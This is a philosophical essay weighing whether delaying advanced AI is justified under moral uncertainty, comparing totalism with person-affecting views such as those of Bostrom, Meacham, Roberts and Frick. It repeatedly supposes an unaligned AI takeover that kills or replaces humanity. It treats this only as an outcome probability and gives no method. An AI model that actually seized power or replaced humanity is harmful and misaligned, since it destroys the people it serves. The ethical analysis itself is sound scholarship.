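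Most people will be unsure whether delay raises or lowers the risk. Someone might think there is a 60 per cent chance that the delay lowers the risk by one point and a 40 per cent chance that it raises it by one point. She should then expect a reduction of 0.2 points, which makes the future gain about 34 times the present loss. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the expected gain disappears, but the deaths caused by the delay remain. The argument can therefore depend on a fairly small difference in confidence about whether slowing down helps.

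### Whether AI successors would replace the lost value

An asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave no later generations of any kind. AI that killed or replaced humanity, however, might build its own civilisation. If the members of that civilisation had good lives, their welfare would count under totalism just as human welfare does, so much of the future value in the calculation might survive human extinction.

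*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* uses this point to argue against slowing AI down. (Unaligned AIs have goals that differ from what humans intended.) The paper considers three moral perspectives, including total utilitarianism, and concludes that significant delay seems clearly beneficial only from the perspective that gives special importance to humanity.

How much this matters depends on how good the AI future would be. Let v be its expected value as a fraction of the value of the human future. Preventing a takeover then saves only 1 − v of the future welfare in the original calculation, and the expected value of delay becomes

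ΔP + c × (1 − v) × ΔF

In the five-year example, the future gain is 220 times the present loss when v is 0, 110 times when v is 0.5, 22 times when v is 0.9, and about 2 times when v is 0.99. With a credence of 10 per cent in totalism, delay is still better if v is below about 0.95. If v equals 1, the future gain is zero and only the present loss counts, so launching early is better. If v is greater than 1, totalism itself favours speed. A future full of suffering AIs would make v negative and strengthen the argument for delay.

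None of this changes ΔP. A takeover that killed everyone would be just as bad for present people even if the AIs that replaced them flourished. Both views count those deaths, but in the example they are not enough to justify a five-year delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point.

There are several reasons to think that v is low. AIs may have no conscious experiences, in which case many theories of welfare imply that nothing can be good or bad for them. Conscious AIs might also use the world's resources for purposes that produce little welfare. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the kinds of beings a civilisation creates may matter much more than their number. The commenter expects that other humans, after reflection, would hold values fairly close to the commenter's own, and notes that the richest people already devote large fractions of their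 wealth to what they claim is altruism. If that trend continues, a human future might spend a substantial share of its resources on making lives go well. This is some evidence that a human future would be valuable, but what rich people call altruism may have little to do with total welfare.

There are also reasons to think that v could be high. If consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of, advanced AIs may well be conscious. Humans have never organised their societies to maximise total welfare, so a future under human control could also fall far short of what is possible.

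*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents the disagreement with a parameter λ. When λ is 0, AI is only a tool, and the resources that unverified AI agents consume for themselves are a pure loss. When λ is 1, AI is humanity's evolutionary descendant, and the same consumption counts as welfare. The paper treats λ as society's choice. But on totalism, whether AIs have welfare does not depend on what society decides, so a society that chose the wrong λ would misjudge how much it could lose.

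The formula uses the expected value of v, so the future still matters to someone who is unsure about v. If she thinks an AI future is equally likely to be worthless or as good as a human one, she should set v at 0.5, which leaves the future gain at 110 times the present loss. But if she gives a 10 per cent chance to AIs creating ten times as much welfare as humans would, and otherwise expects their future to be worthless, then v is 1. The argument for delay then fails, even though she thinks the AI future will probably have no value. A small chance of an enormous future counts in favour of AI successors just as it counts in favour of human survival.

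The potential size of digital populations makes such ratios more plausible. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster could support about 10¹⁶ times as many simulated human lives as biological ones. But a civilisation under human control could also create digital minds, so v would depend on which civilisation created more of them and gave them better lives. People who value humanity's survival for its own sake have a reason for delay even if v is 1, but they would have to add that value to totalism, which counts only welfare.

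## Which person-affecting views value present people as totalism does

Premise 1 holds for totalism and the present-only view, which have ratio agreement whenever future people's welfare stays the same. But an obvious weakness of the present-only view is that it gives no weight to a child conceived next year, even if our choices make her life miserable. Someone drawn to person-affecting ethics may therefore prefer a more elaborate view. The argument for delay applies to that person only if the view they prefer also values changes to present people's welfare in the same ratios as totalism.

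### People who would exist anyway

On necessitarianism, as Greaves and Ord define it, an outcome's value is the total welfare of everyone who will exist whichever option one picks. This includes everyone alive at the time of choice, because no option can undo their existence, and any future people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice. If an option changes only present people's welfare, its value changes by the same amount on necessitarianism as on totalism, so the ratios between such changes are also the same.

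The group contains few future people when the choice is large. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain why in *The Paralysis Argument*, using the example of a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly speeds up or slows down other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child then changes other people's days, and so which children they conceive.

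A five-year delay to AI would change jobs, prices and daily routines all over the world, so within months almost everyone conceived would probably be a different person than without the delay. Even if this took a full year, only about 130 million future people would exist whether or not AI was delayed, compared with 8.2 billion people alive now. Necessitarianism, which counts only people who will exist either way, is therefore very close to the present-only view in practice.

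A commenter on H.F.'s forum post about permanently limiting AI suggests that large future populations of necessary people may dominate even person-affecting views. This can't be true of extinction, because someone who will exist only if humanity survives is not someone who will exist anyway, however stable the pattern of conceptions. But it could be true of a catastrophe that leaves humanity alive but worse off. Suppose the danger in the five-year example were a permanently worse society, in which the same number of people live equally long lives of half the quality. Lowering the chance of this by one percentage point would be worth 3.5 × 10¹³ life-years to future people, while present people would lose about 3.8 × 10¹¹ life-years on balance. If just over 1 per cent of those future people would exist either way, necessitarianism would favour the delay, as totalism does, and there would be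 no conflict for a common scale to settle.

### Harm as a shortfall from the best available life

Two of the best-known harm-based views in population ethics don't distinguish between a death caused by AI and a death caused by delay, even though AI would kill the first victim and the second would die of a disease that nobody cured in time.

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, defines a person's peak as the highest welfare she has in any available outcome. An outcome harms her by the amount that her welfare in it falls short of her peak. The harm of an option is the sum of these shortfalls for everyone who exists in its outcome, and on Meacham's view one should choose an option that minimises this sum. In one of his examples, two people can have 10 each, or one can have 15 and the other 0. Their peaks are 15 and 10. The first option does 5 units of harm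 and the second does 10, so the first is better by 5. The first is also better by 5 on totalism, because its total welfare is 20 and the second's is 15.

The match is no accident. Present people exist in every outcome, so for them

harm(X) = (sum of their peaks) − P(X)

and the sum of peaks is the same for every option. When one compares two options it drops out:

harm(X) − harm(Y) = P(Y) − P(X)

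A new option can raise someone's peak welfare, but this adds the same amount to her harm under every other option, so it doesn't change how those options compare. For present people, uncertainty doesn't change how options compare either. Meacham assumes that agents know what each option will lead to, and *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) reviews the many difficulties of extending views like this to uncertain choices. For present people, however, one can compare each person's expected welfare with her best expected welfare, or calculate her shortfall in every possible state of the world and average the results. Both methods measure every option against the same peaks, so the peaks don't affect the ranking. A patient who dies during a delay is therefore harmed as much as someone killed by AI, if both lose the same number of years.

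Meacham's view differs from totalism about future people. It gives people a welfare of 0 in outcomes where they never exist, and counts harm only to those who do exist. Creating someone whose life is worse than nothing therefore harms that person, but failing to create a happy person harms no one. Future lives can count against humanity's survival but never in its favour, and critics have objected that such views oblige humanity to die out. Meacham replies, among other things, that one might measure harm by a future person's expected welfare, which would usually be positive.

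If Meacham's reply fails, the argument for delay becomes somewhat weaker. Suppose that 1 per cent of future people will have lives as bad as 100 good years are good. The five-year delay makes survival one percentage point more likely, so on his view it adds an expected 7 × 10¹¹ life-years of harm. Someone who divides her credence between his view and totalism would then need about 1.4 per cent credence in totalism to justify the delay, up from about 0.5 per cent.

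In other cases Meacham's view is closer to totalism than necessitarianism is. He pairs as many people as possible across outcomes, even when they have different parents and genes, and treats each pair as one person when measuring harm. Nearly everyone in the permanently worse society would then have a better-off counterpart, so preventing that society would matter as much on his view as on totalism.

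Melinda Roberts reaches a similar position, which she calls variabilism, by distinguishing between losses instead of between people. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) says that people sustain a loss, or a harm, whenever an outcome deprives them of an available benefit. A death from late medicine clearly qualifies. But a loss matters morally only if the person who sustains it exists at some time in that outcome. She discusses Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but infertile. In her figures, present people have 10 each if they all take the pill, but if many don't, present people have 8 each and many later people exist with 10 each. If everyone takes the pill, the later people lose a great deal, but variabilism doesn't count their losses because they never exist in that outcome.

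Present people exist in every outcome, so all their losses can count, but it is less clear how much each loss counts. Roberts's condition only excludes some losses from counting, and she allows that her welfare figures may show only which level is higher, not by how much. A review of her book *The Existence Puzzles* notes that she defends nine moral principles but offers no complete theory. Meacham suggests that one can think of his view as a quantitative version of hers. Variabilism alone does not give totalism's ratios for present people, but it does when combined with his way of adding up losses.

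### Deaths one causes and deaths one fails to prevent

The ratios no longer hold if causing harm counts for more than failing to help. MacAskill and Mogensen distinguish two principles behind this common belief. Under the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. Under the Harm Benefit Asymmetry, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. They illustrate the effect with enchanted dice. If you roll them, a low score saves a life, a high score kills someone, and you gain a dollar either way. Most people who accept the two principles would refuse to roll, although the lives cancel out in a simple sum of welfare and the dollar is a gain.

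Launching AI is like rolling dice if it may kill some people and cure others. In a small case that shows the effect on the ratios, three options leave future people's welfare unchanged, and each death deprives the victim of 100 life-years. On the harm-weighted view, causing a death counts three times as much as failing to prevent one.

| Option | Totalism | Harm-weighted view |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0 | 0 |
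| Two people die because medicine comes late | −200 | −200 |
| AI kills one person | −100 | −300 |

The late medicine is twice as bad as the AI accident on totalism, but two thirds as bad on the harm-weighted view. No single scale makes the two views agree about both kinds of death. If the scale is set so that they agree about deaths from delay, k (the multiplier on the person-affecting view's values) is 1, and the AI accident counts as 300 life-years on the harm-weighted view. If it is set so that they agree about the accident, k is one third, and each death from delay counts as about 33 life-years on that view.

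Giving extra weight to deaths caused by AI strengthens an AI developer's case for waiting, whichever type of death is used to set the scale. On the present-only view, the five-year delay loses 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years. If a death caused by AI counts three times as much as a death from delay, the loss shrinks to 0.9 × 10¹¹ when deaths from delay keep their present-only value, and to 0.3 × 10¹¹ when deaths caused by AI keep theirs. At a weight above about 3.8, the harm-weighted view favours the delay.

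However, whether delaying AI harms present people depends on who is choosing and what counts as causing a death. On the account in *Harming as Causing Harm*, one harms people by causing them pain, disease or death, and a company that slows its own research has not caused anyone's cancer. Unruh, in a doctoral thesis on long-term decisions, holds that behaviour can be harmful either by contributing causally to a harmed condition or by making a difference to it, and a delay certainly makes a difference. A government that bans AI development also stops others from helping, rather than just declining to help, much like someone who locks the door of a pharmacy. Patients might reasonably say that the ban harmed them.

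Suppose that a government causes the deaths from delay but only fails to prevent the deaths from AI. With the same triple weight, and deaths from AI as the anchor, the present loss grows to about 1.2 × 10¹² life-years. The future gain is still 59 times as large as this loss, down from 220 times. For someone with a credence of 10 per cent in totalism, the ban becomes the worse choice only if causing a death is at least about 18 times as bad as failing to prevent one. A common scale can't represent an absolute prohibition on causing deaths, because such a prohibition has no finite weight.

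The distinction between doing and allowing is not specific to person-affecting views, since a totalist about outcomes can also believe that killing is worse than letting die. Someone who is confident of this, and unsure only whether future people count, should use the same weights in both of her theories, and the ratios then match again. The ratios differ only for someone who is also unsure about harm, and who divides her credence between plain totalism and a harm-weighted person-affecting view.

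MacAskill and Mogensen think the two principles are unstable anyway. Since almost every act changes who will exist, almost every act leads to distant deaths as well as distant rescues. If the deaths count for more, people should do as little as possible. They think the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a highly demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term. Anyone who accepts this duty will be closer to the totalist's conclusion about delay than the harm-weighted figures imply.

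### Complaints that do not add up

Some philosophers reject adding up gains and losses across people. Steuwer argues in a doctoral thesis that respect for the separateness of persons requires considering each person's point of view separately. One simple way to do this (not necessarily Steuwer's) is to measure each person's complaint against an option by how much she stands to lose from it, and to choose the option whose largest complaint is smallest. By this rule, the late medicine and the AI accident in the small case are equally bad, because the largest complaint against each is 100 life-years.

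Judging each option by the largest complaint any one person has against it distorts the scale far more than giving harm triple weight. A dying patient who could have lived another 1,400 years has a complaint of 1,400 life-years against the five-year delay. A healthy young person's complaint against launching early is an extra one per cent risk of losing 1,400 years, or 14 life-years. Launching early is therefore better by 1,386 life-years on this view.

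The size of this advantage on totalism's scale depends on the anchor. If the anchor is one extra year for one person, k is 1, and the advantage of launching early is 1,386 life-years, which is negligible next to a future gain of 7 × 10¹³. But both views also agree that giving everyone alive an extra year is good. This is worth 8.2 billion life-years on totalism but only one on the largest-complaint view, since each person would lose just one year without it. With that as the anchor, k is 8.2 billion, and the advantage of launching early becomes 1.1 × 10¹³ life-years. Delay then requires a credence of about 14 per cent in totalism, so at 10 per cent launching early is better. Both anchors concern only present people's welfare, and the agreement between the theories gives no reason to prefer one anchor to the other.

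### Reasons that depend on someone's existence

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, explains the slogan in his title by comparing creating people to making promises. If you promise to walk a friend's dog, you have a reason to walk it, but being able to keep such a promise is no reason to make it. Frick thinks that reasons to give people good lives have the same form. We have a reason to ensure that, *if* we create a person, her life is worth living, and we can satisfy it either by giving her such a life or by not creating her.

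Two rules turn conditional reasons into unconditional ones. If a person would have a miserable life whatever one did, one can comply with the conditional reason only by not creating her, so one has an unconditional reason not to create her. If she already exists, one can no longer comply by not creating her, so the reason to make her life go well becomes unconditional. The second rule applies to all present people. Frick says that anyone who can give either a moderate benefit to one existing person or a large benefit to another has an unconditional reason to do each, and a stronger reason to provide the larger.

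These verdicts can match totalism's ratios, though their grounds are different. For a totalist, a cure is good because it adds to the welfare in the world. For Frick, "People's well-being matters because people matter." (Whether this makes it a different kind of value is a separate question from whether the ratios agree.)

The match with totalism also depends on how the strength of a reason to benefit someone changes with her welfare. Frick allows that the reason may weaken as she becomes better off. If its strength were proportional to the increase in the square root of her welfare, raising her from 0 to 25 would count as much as raising her from 25 to 100, while on totalism the second improvement counts three times as much. Greaves and Ord point out that totalist and person-affecting views both have versions that give priority to the worse off, so this need not be a disagreement about who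 counts. If both views use the same priority weights, the ratios match again.

Frick's view of future people is also closer to totalism than the slogan suggests. He holds that anyone who is going to create one of two different people has a reason to create the happier one. This gives us reason to prefer a good society to a permanently worse one, even if different people would live in each. He also argues that his position is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival. Someone who accepts his view and shares that concern may favour the delay without giving totalism any credence.

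*Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to improve states of affairs with reasons to care about individuals. If this is right, it should lower our credence in his view, but it doesn't change the view's ratios for present people.

### How much credence the shared scale covers

The views differ, then, in how much common ground they share with totalism.

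| View | Totalism's ratios for present people? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Present-only view | Yes | None |
| Necessitarianism | Yes | None |
| Meacham's harm minimisation | Yes | None |
| Roberts's variabilism | Partly | Losses must count in proportion to their size |
| Frick's conditional reasons | Partly | Reasons must grow in proportion to welfare, or with the same priority weights as on totalism |
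| Harm-weighted views | Partly | Ratios match only among deaths of one kind, unless the totalist uses the same weights |
| Largest-complaint view | No | The scale depends on how many people the anchor benefits |
| Cyclic or merely ordinal views | No | There are no ratios to match |

A defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't need every person-affecting view to fit the scale. Anyone with some credence in the present-only view or a close variant can compare that part of their credence with totalism, and the comparison strongly favours delay. Suppose someone has a credence of 10 per cent in totalism, 20 per cent in the present-only view and 70 per cent in views that don't fit the scale. The first two together give the five-year delay an expected advantage of 6.9 × 10¹² life-years. If the remaining views also favour delay, as harm-weighted views may for a developer, they strengthen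 the case for it.

But she can't ignore the 70 per cent just because it is hard to measure. If those views favour launching early, they will reverse the result once they put the present loss at more than about 31 times the present-only figure. Most departures from totalism's ratios, including a triple weight for harm, are much too small to do that. The largest-complaint view could reverse it if the anchor is a year of life for everyone, because it then puts the loss at 36 times the present-only figure. Its influence is negligible if the anchor is a year of life for one person.

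## How to value the longer lives that AI might bring to present people

Totalism and the present-only view have the same ratios for present people only if they also share an account of what makes a life go better and by how much. This is easy to assume for ordinary medicine, since most treatments add a few years of a familiar kind. But people who die during a delay to AI would each lose an assumed 1,400 further years. Nobody knows from experience what the later centuries of such a life would be worth, so people who agree about every treatment now in use could still disagree about those centuries.

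### Bostrom's four adjustments

Bostrom first looks for the delay that gives present people the most years of life, counting all years equally. He then adjusts this calculation in four ways. The first three adjustments build on one another. When the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent a year, they change the best delay as follows.

| What counts | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
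| Years of life | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing value for added years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting here means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life instead of 40, which is 35 times as many. After discounting, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18, so there is much less to gain from hurrying.

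Better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect and shortens the best delay, but only up to a point. By Bostrom's formula, even an unlimited improvement would leave a best delay of about 3.6 years at a starting risk of 50 per cent. Once the life to come is good enough, all that matters is surviving to enjoy it, and a botched launch threatens that as much as disease does. Quality also changes the effect of discounting. When Bostrom raises the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent, the best delay grows from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality stays the same, but shrinks from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality doubles, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for a much better life.

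How much better life could become is disputed. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth. With a realistic aversion to risk, their planner sacrifices a lot to reduce the danger, and may give up on transformative AI if some danger remains. They find that this result can change only if there is no upper limit to how good a moment of life can be.

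Diminishing value means that ten more years matter less to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390 than to someone who would otherwise die at 30. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of doubling their remaining years. He uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling someone's years then multiplies their value by about 1.67, which is less than the factor of 2 needed to make the gamble break even.

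These three adjustments matter more when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years with discounting, falls back to zero with doubled quality, and rises to 4.4 years with diminishing value.

Bostrom gives no figures for his last adjustment, extra weight for people who are worse off, but he argues that it favours an earlier launch. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. However, the effect depends on whether the worse off are people with few years left, who are mostly old, or people who have lived few years so far, who are young and can wait. Bostrom rejects giving extra weight to people just because they have lived fewer years. He considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of a genetic condition,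 and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just because he is younger.

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. Elderly patients would then lose almost nothing from a delay, while an early launch could deprive young people of valuable years, so the best delay would be significantly longer. Bostrom thinks much of this view's appeal comes from the illness and loneliness of old age, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

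A better quality of life need not affect the comparison between present and future people, because future people would live in the same improved world. If everyone's life after the launch is twice as good, the present loss and the future gain in the five-year example both double, so the gain is still about 220 times the loss. Giving extra weight to the worse off can change the comparison more. Tripling the weight of patients who die during the delay lowers the ratio of gain to loss to 59, as in the example of the government ban.

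### When the two views value added years differently

Suppose instead that the totalist counts added years equally and the present-only view gives them diminishing value. The anchor then affects the result. Compare two extensions of a life, one from 40 to 80 years and the other from 80 to 1,400. Counted equally, the second is worth

(1,400 − 80) / (80 − 40) = 33

times as much as the first. If the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, the second is worth only

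(√1,400 − √80) / (√80 − √40) ≈ 11

times as much. Equating the shorter extension across the two views makes it worth 40 life-years on both, and the longer one is then worth about 435 life-years on the present-only view. Equating the longer extension makes that one worth 1,320 life-years on both, and the shorter one rises to about 121 on the present-only view. The two anchors put the present-only view on scales that differ by a factor of three. The square root is a steep curve, however. With the power of 0.74 that Bostrom uses, the longer extension is worth about 18 times the shorter, and the factor drops to 1.8.

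The five-year delay deprives 310 million people of their long lives and saves an expected 82 million from extinction, a net loss of 228 million. If each of them loses the years from age 80 to 1,400, and future people live for 100 years each, the future gain compares with the present-only loss as follows.

| Totalism | Present-only view | Anchor | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Equal value | Either | 230 |
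| Equal value | Square root | 40 to 80 | 710 |
| Equal value | Square root | 80 to 1,400 | 230 |
| Square root | Equal value | 40 to 80 | 360 |
| Square root | Equal value | 80 to 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Square root | Square root | Either | 1,100 |

(The first figure is 230 and not 220 because each death now costs 1,320 years instead of 1,400.)

In this table, diminishing value never weakens the case for delay and often strengthens it, because it lowers the value of one very long life relative to many shorter ones. If every year counts equally, extending a life from 80 to 1,400 years is worth as much as 13 whole lives of 100 years, but if a life's value is the square root of its length, the extension is worth fewer than three. The effect is smaller if future people also live for 1,400 years, because a steady population of 7 billion would then contain a fourteenth as many people over the same period.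 The last three figures then become 95, 290 and 290.

A threefold change in scale is therefore small compared with the totalist's lead. In the original example, tripling the present-only loss raises the credence in totalism needed to justify the delay from about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent. For someone with a credence of 10 per cent, the loss would have to be multiplied by more than 24 before launching early became the better choice.

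### Why death is bad for the person who dies

The ancient philosopher Epicurus held that death is not bad for the person who dies, because she no longer exists to suffer from it. Most philosophers who disagree accept the deprivation account, on which death is bad for someone because it takes away the good things her life would otherwise have contained. *Good to die* describes this account while criticising Fred Feldman, one of its best-known defenders. On this account, a patient who misses 1,400 good years has lost 1,400 years' worth of good things. This fits the calculations so far, in which her loss is the difference between the life she has and the longer life she could have had.

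Totalism doesn't depend on the deprivation account. Even if Epicurus was right that death doesn't harm the person who dies, a world in which people live longer good lives contains more welfare, so it is still better on totalism. But if a person-affecting argument against delay relies only on death being bad for patients, it would fail if Epicurus was right, and so would the same view's argument against killing everyone through an early launch.

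The philosopher Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account holds that how bad a death is depends on how much good it deprives the victim of and on how closely her mind at death is connected to the mind that would have enjoyed that good. Memories, intentions and character all contribute to this connection. The account explains why many people think dying is worse for a 20-year-old than for a newborn, even though the newborn loses more years. The newborn has almost no psychological ties to the adult she would become.

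Most adults have strong ties to themselves in ten years' time, but their ties to themselves in a thousand years might be as weak as a newborn's ties to its own future. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's interest in her future falls by 1 per cent with each further year. Her next 40 years then count for about 33 years, and her next 1,400 for only about 100. The longer future is therefore worth about three times as much to her as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, as it would be if every year counted equally.

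*Death's Badness and Time-Relativity* defends John Martin Fischer and Anthony Brueckner's related view that death is bad only insofar as it takes away goods that it was rational for the person to care about. They use this condition to explain why people mind dying early but don't mind having been born late. If it is rational to care less about the distant future, the condition could also reduce the loss from missing a very long life, but it doesn't by itself imply that caring less is rational.

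A totalist has no reason to apply a discount based on psychological ties. The welfare of the person who wakes up in a thousand years adds to the total whether she is still the patient or has changed so much that she is really someone else. On a person-affecting view, this difference matters a great deal, because the present patient's claim to those years weakens the more the later self resembles a new person.

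### When new people take the place of the dead

Even if both views value a patient's extra years equally, they may differ on the net value of saving her. Suppose the Earth can support only a fixed number of people, so everyone who stays alive takes the place of a new person. If a cured patient lives for another 1,400 years, new people get 1,400 fewer years of life. On totalism, that loss cancels her gain, while on the present-only view the cure is worth the full 1,400 life-years.

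Using this net effect as the anchor would be a mistake, because the outcomes being compared differ in F as well as in P. If nine tenths of the patient's extra years replaced years that new people would have lived, the cure would add 140 life-years on totalism and 1,400 on the present-only view. Equating the two would set the multiplier k at one tenth, a value that neither view justifies.

Replacement makes little difference to the sum. In the five-year example, if new people made up for all the life-years that present people lose on balance, the future gain would rise by 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years, or less than 0.5 per cent.

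### What present people want for their children and for humanity

Counting only the length and quality of people's own lives leaves out what they want for others, such as friends and relatives. In Bostrom's example, a grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to spare, but they may want to hurry for her sake. Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out.

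The wish that humanity should survive has no such counterpart. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out concern for future generations and mostly counts people's well-being, not their preferences. Haggstrom calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they want, and would care mainly about long and pleasant lives if they thought more clearly. He rejects that reply when pursuing longer lives may mean a 95 per cent chance that everyone is killed. In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that people may have preferences about possible future generations, and gives this as one reason why what people say they want may differ from what is best for them.

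Whether such wishes belong in P depends partly on whether people are worse off when their wishes go unfulfilled. If welfare consists only of experiences, a sudden extinction that nobody sees coming harms people only by depriving them of future experiences. If welfare includes getting what one wants, extinction may also harm them by leaving those wishes unfulfilled. But this harm would depend on events after their deaths, and philosophers disagree about whether such events can harm anyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Including these wishes in P could also count the same concern twice. Someone may want humanity to survive because she believes that future lives have value, and her credence in totalism already accounts for that belief.

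It is hard to tell how strong these wishes are. People in many countries are having fewer children, and governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. But governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and most people would probably be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if nobody alive suffered in any other way.

Present people's wishes for humanity to survive would have to be very strong for the present-only view to favour the five-year delay. For a reduction in risk of one percentage point to make up for the deaths, having those wishes frustrated would have to be as bad for each person as losing about 3,900 years of life, on top of the 1,400 years that extinction would take from them. If the delay reduced the risk by three points, about 370 years would be enough. Most people would probably give up less than either figure for humanity's survival.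 For people who do care that much, the present-only view would also favour delay.

### Whether one account of welfare can serve both views

A defender of the argument for delay can reply that these are all disputes about welfare, while totalism and the present-only view disagree only about whose welfare counts. The defender would therefore use one account of welfare for both views, which makes the ratios match again. If each added year is worth less than the last, that is true for totalists too. If frustrated wishes make a present person's life worse, they lower P by the same amount on both views.

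This also helps someone who can't decide on a single account of welfare. She can calculate the expected value of delay separately for each account. If delay is better on all of them, it is better overall, however she weighs the accounts against one another, because adding positive numbers always gives a positive number. With a credence of 10 per cent in totalism, the five-year delay is better whether added years have equal or diminishing value, and it remains better if patients who die during the delay get triple weight. (This assumes that her credence in totalism is the same on every account.)

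The reply can fail if future life-years are discounted. Suppose that a year of life loses 3 per cent of its value for every year it lies in the future, whoever lives it. At that rate, a million years of life for 7 billion people counts for no more than about 33 years without discounting. The one-point reduction in risk is then worth about 2.3 × 10⁹ discounted life-years to future people, while present people lose about 7.4 × 10⁹ on balance, so delay is worse even if future people count. But someone who discounts in this way has given up totalism as defined here, which gives a person's welfare the same weight whenever she lives.

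The result is very different if people instead discount the later years of their own lives. Measured from birth, a future life of 100 years then counts for about 32 years, and a present person's 1,400 further years count for about 33. The future gain becomes roughly 3,000 times the present loss. A discount rate of 3 per cent can therefore reverse the argument if it applies to the date, or make it more than ten times as strong if it applies to each person's own future.

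The time-relative interest account causes a different problem, because a totalist can't adopt it as a way of valuing outcomes. She may accept that a newborn's death is less bad for the newborn than a 20-year-old's death is for him, but she still adds up all the welfare each would have had. Someone who combines totalism with a present-only view based on time-relative interests therefore has to choose an anchor, a stretch of a present person's life that both views value equally. With the 1 per cent yearly decline, using the next 40 years as the anchor makes the future gain about 2,500 times the present loss. Using the whole 1,400 years brings it back to about 220 times.

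A stranger choice, equating the last 400 of those 1,400 years with 400 life-years on totalism, would reverse the verdict. Those years are worth almost nothing on the time-relative account, so equating them would inflate everything else on the present-only view until the present loss was about 30 times the future gain. Mismatched ratios can thus distort the comparison by far more than the factor of three in the square-root example. But on the time-relative account, a person's interest in distant years is weak because her ties to that later self are weak, which is a reason not to use those years as the anchor. Her interest in next year is almost undiminished, so next year is the better anchor, and using it makes the case for delay stronger than it was when all years counted equally.

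## Whether agreeing on comparisons means agreeing on amounts

If totalism and the present-only view share an account of welfare, they agree on every ratio between changes to present people's welfare. Premise 2 adds that they agree on amounts, so that a year of a present person's life has the same value on both views. This doesn't follow from premise 1. Two people can agree that a house is worth three times as much as a flat but disagree about what either is worth.

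### What a ranking of gambles leaves open

The usual way to find the ratios between values in a moral theory is to look at how it ranks gambles. Suppose that on some theory, 30 extra years of life for certain are exactly as good as a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of 40 extra years and a 25 per cent chance of none. Then 30 extra years must have three quarters of the value of 40. Enough comparisons of this kind reveal every ratio. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any ranking of gambles that meets a few conditions matches a ranking by the expected value of some value function.

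But the ranking of gambles does not fix the unit of value, because the gamble and the certain gain still tie if every value is multiplied by a thousand. According to the arbitrary-unit argument, a moral theory contains nothing beyond such a ranking, so there is no fact about whether a life-year has more value on one theory than on another.

Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, offers a counter-example to the rule of maximising expected moral value, and suggests that the rule fails because it falsely assumes that comparisons of value between theories are meaningful. Tarsney lists Hudson (1989) among the early sources of such doubts. Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, argued that ethical systems involve fundamentally different views of the ethical world, so comparing how strongly they support or oppose an action is "intrinsically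 invalid". Gracely was considering cases where the most plausible system mildly supports an action and a less plausible one strongly condemns it.

Gracely concluded that people should act on the most defensible ethical system. Someone with 90 per cent credence in the present-only view would then launch AI early whenever delay would harm present people on balance, whether humanity can expect another thousand years or another billion. If her credence in totalism rose past one half, she would have to switch to delay, even if many more people died as a result than in the five-year example. The size of the future would affect only what totalism recommends, not how much influence it has.

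One can accept some comparisons between theories and still deny that two theories assign equal amounts of value whenever their ratios match. Suppose utilitarianism counts every year of life equally, while another theory values a life at the square root of its length in years. Two 16-year-olds will each live another nine years if a doctor saves them. On both theories, saving both is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on the square-root theory, so if matching ratios implied equal amounts, one square-root unit would equal nine utilitarian units. If the patients are 64 instead, saving both is still twice as good as saving one, but saving one is worth only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the square-root theory. One square-root unit would then equal about 16.5 utilitarian units, which contradicts the first result.

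This contradiction doesn't arise for totalism and the present-only view, because their ratios match for all changes to P when F stays the same. But they avoid it whether k, the multiplier on the present-only view's values, is 1 or 1,000.

### Whether the argument proves too much

A common reply to the arbitrary-unit argument is that it would rule out every comparison between moral views, including ones people make easily. For example, someone who says she takes tax evasion far more seriously than she did ten years ago is comparing her present moral view with her old one. Her friends understand her and could probably tell whether she means it from how much money she would now give up to avoid cheating.

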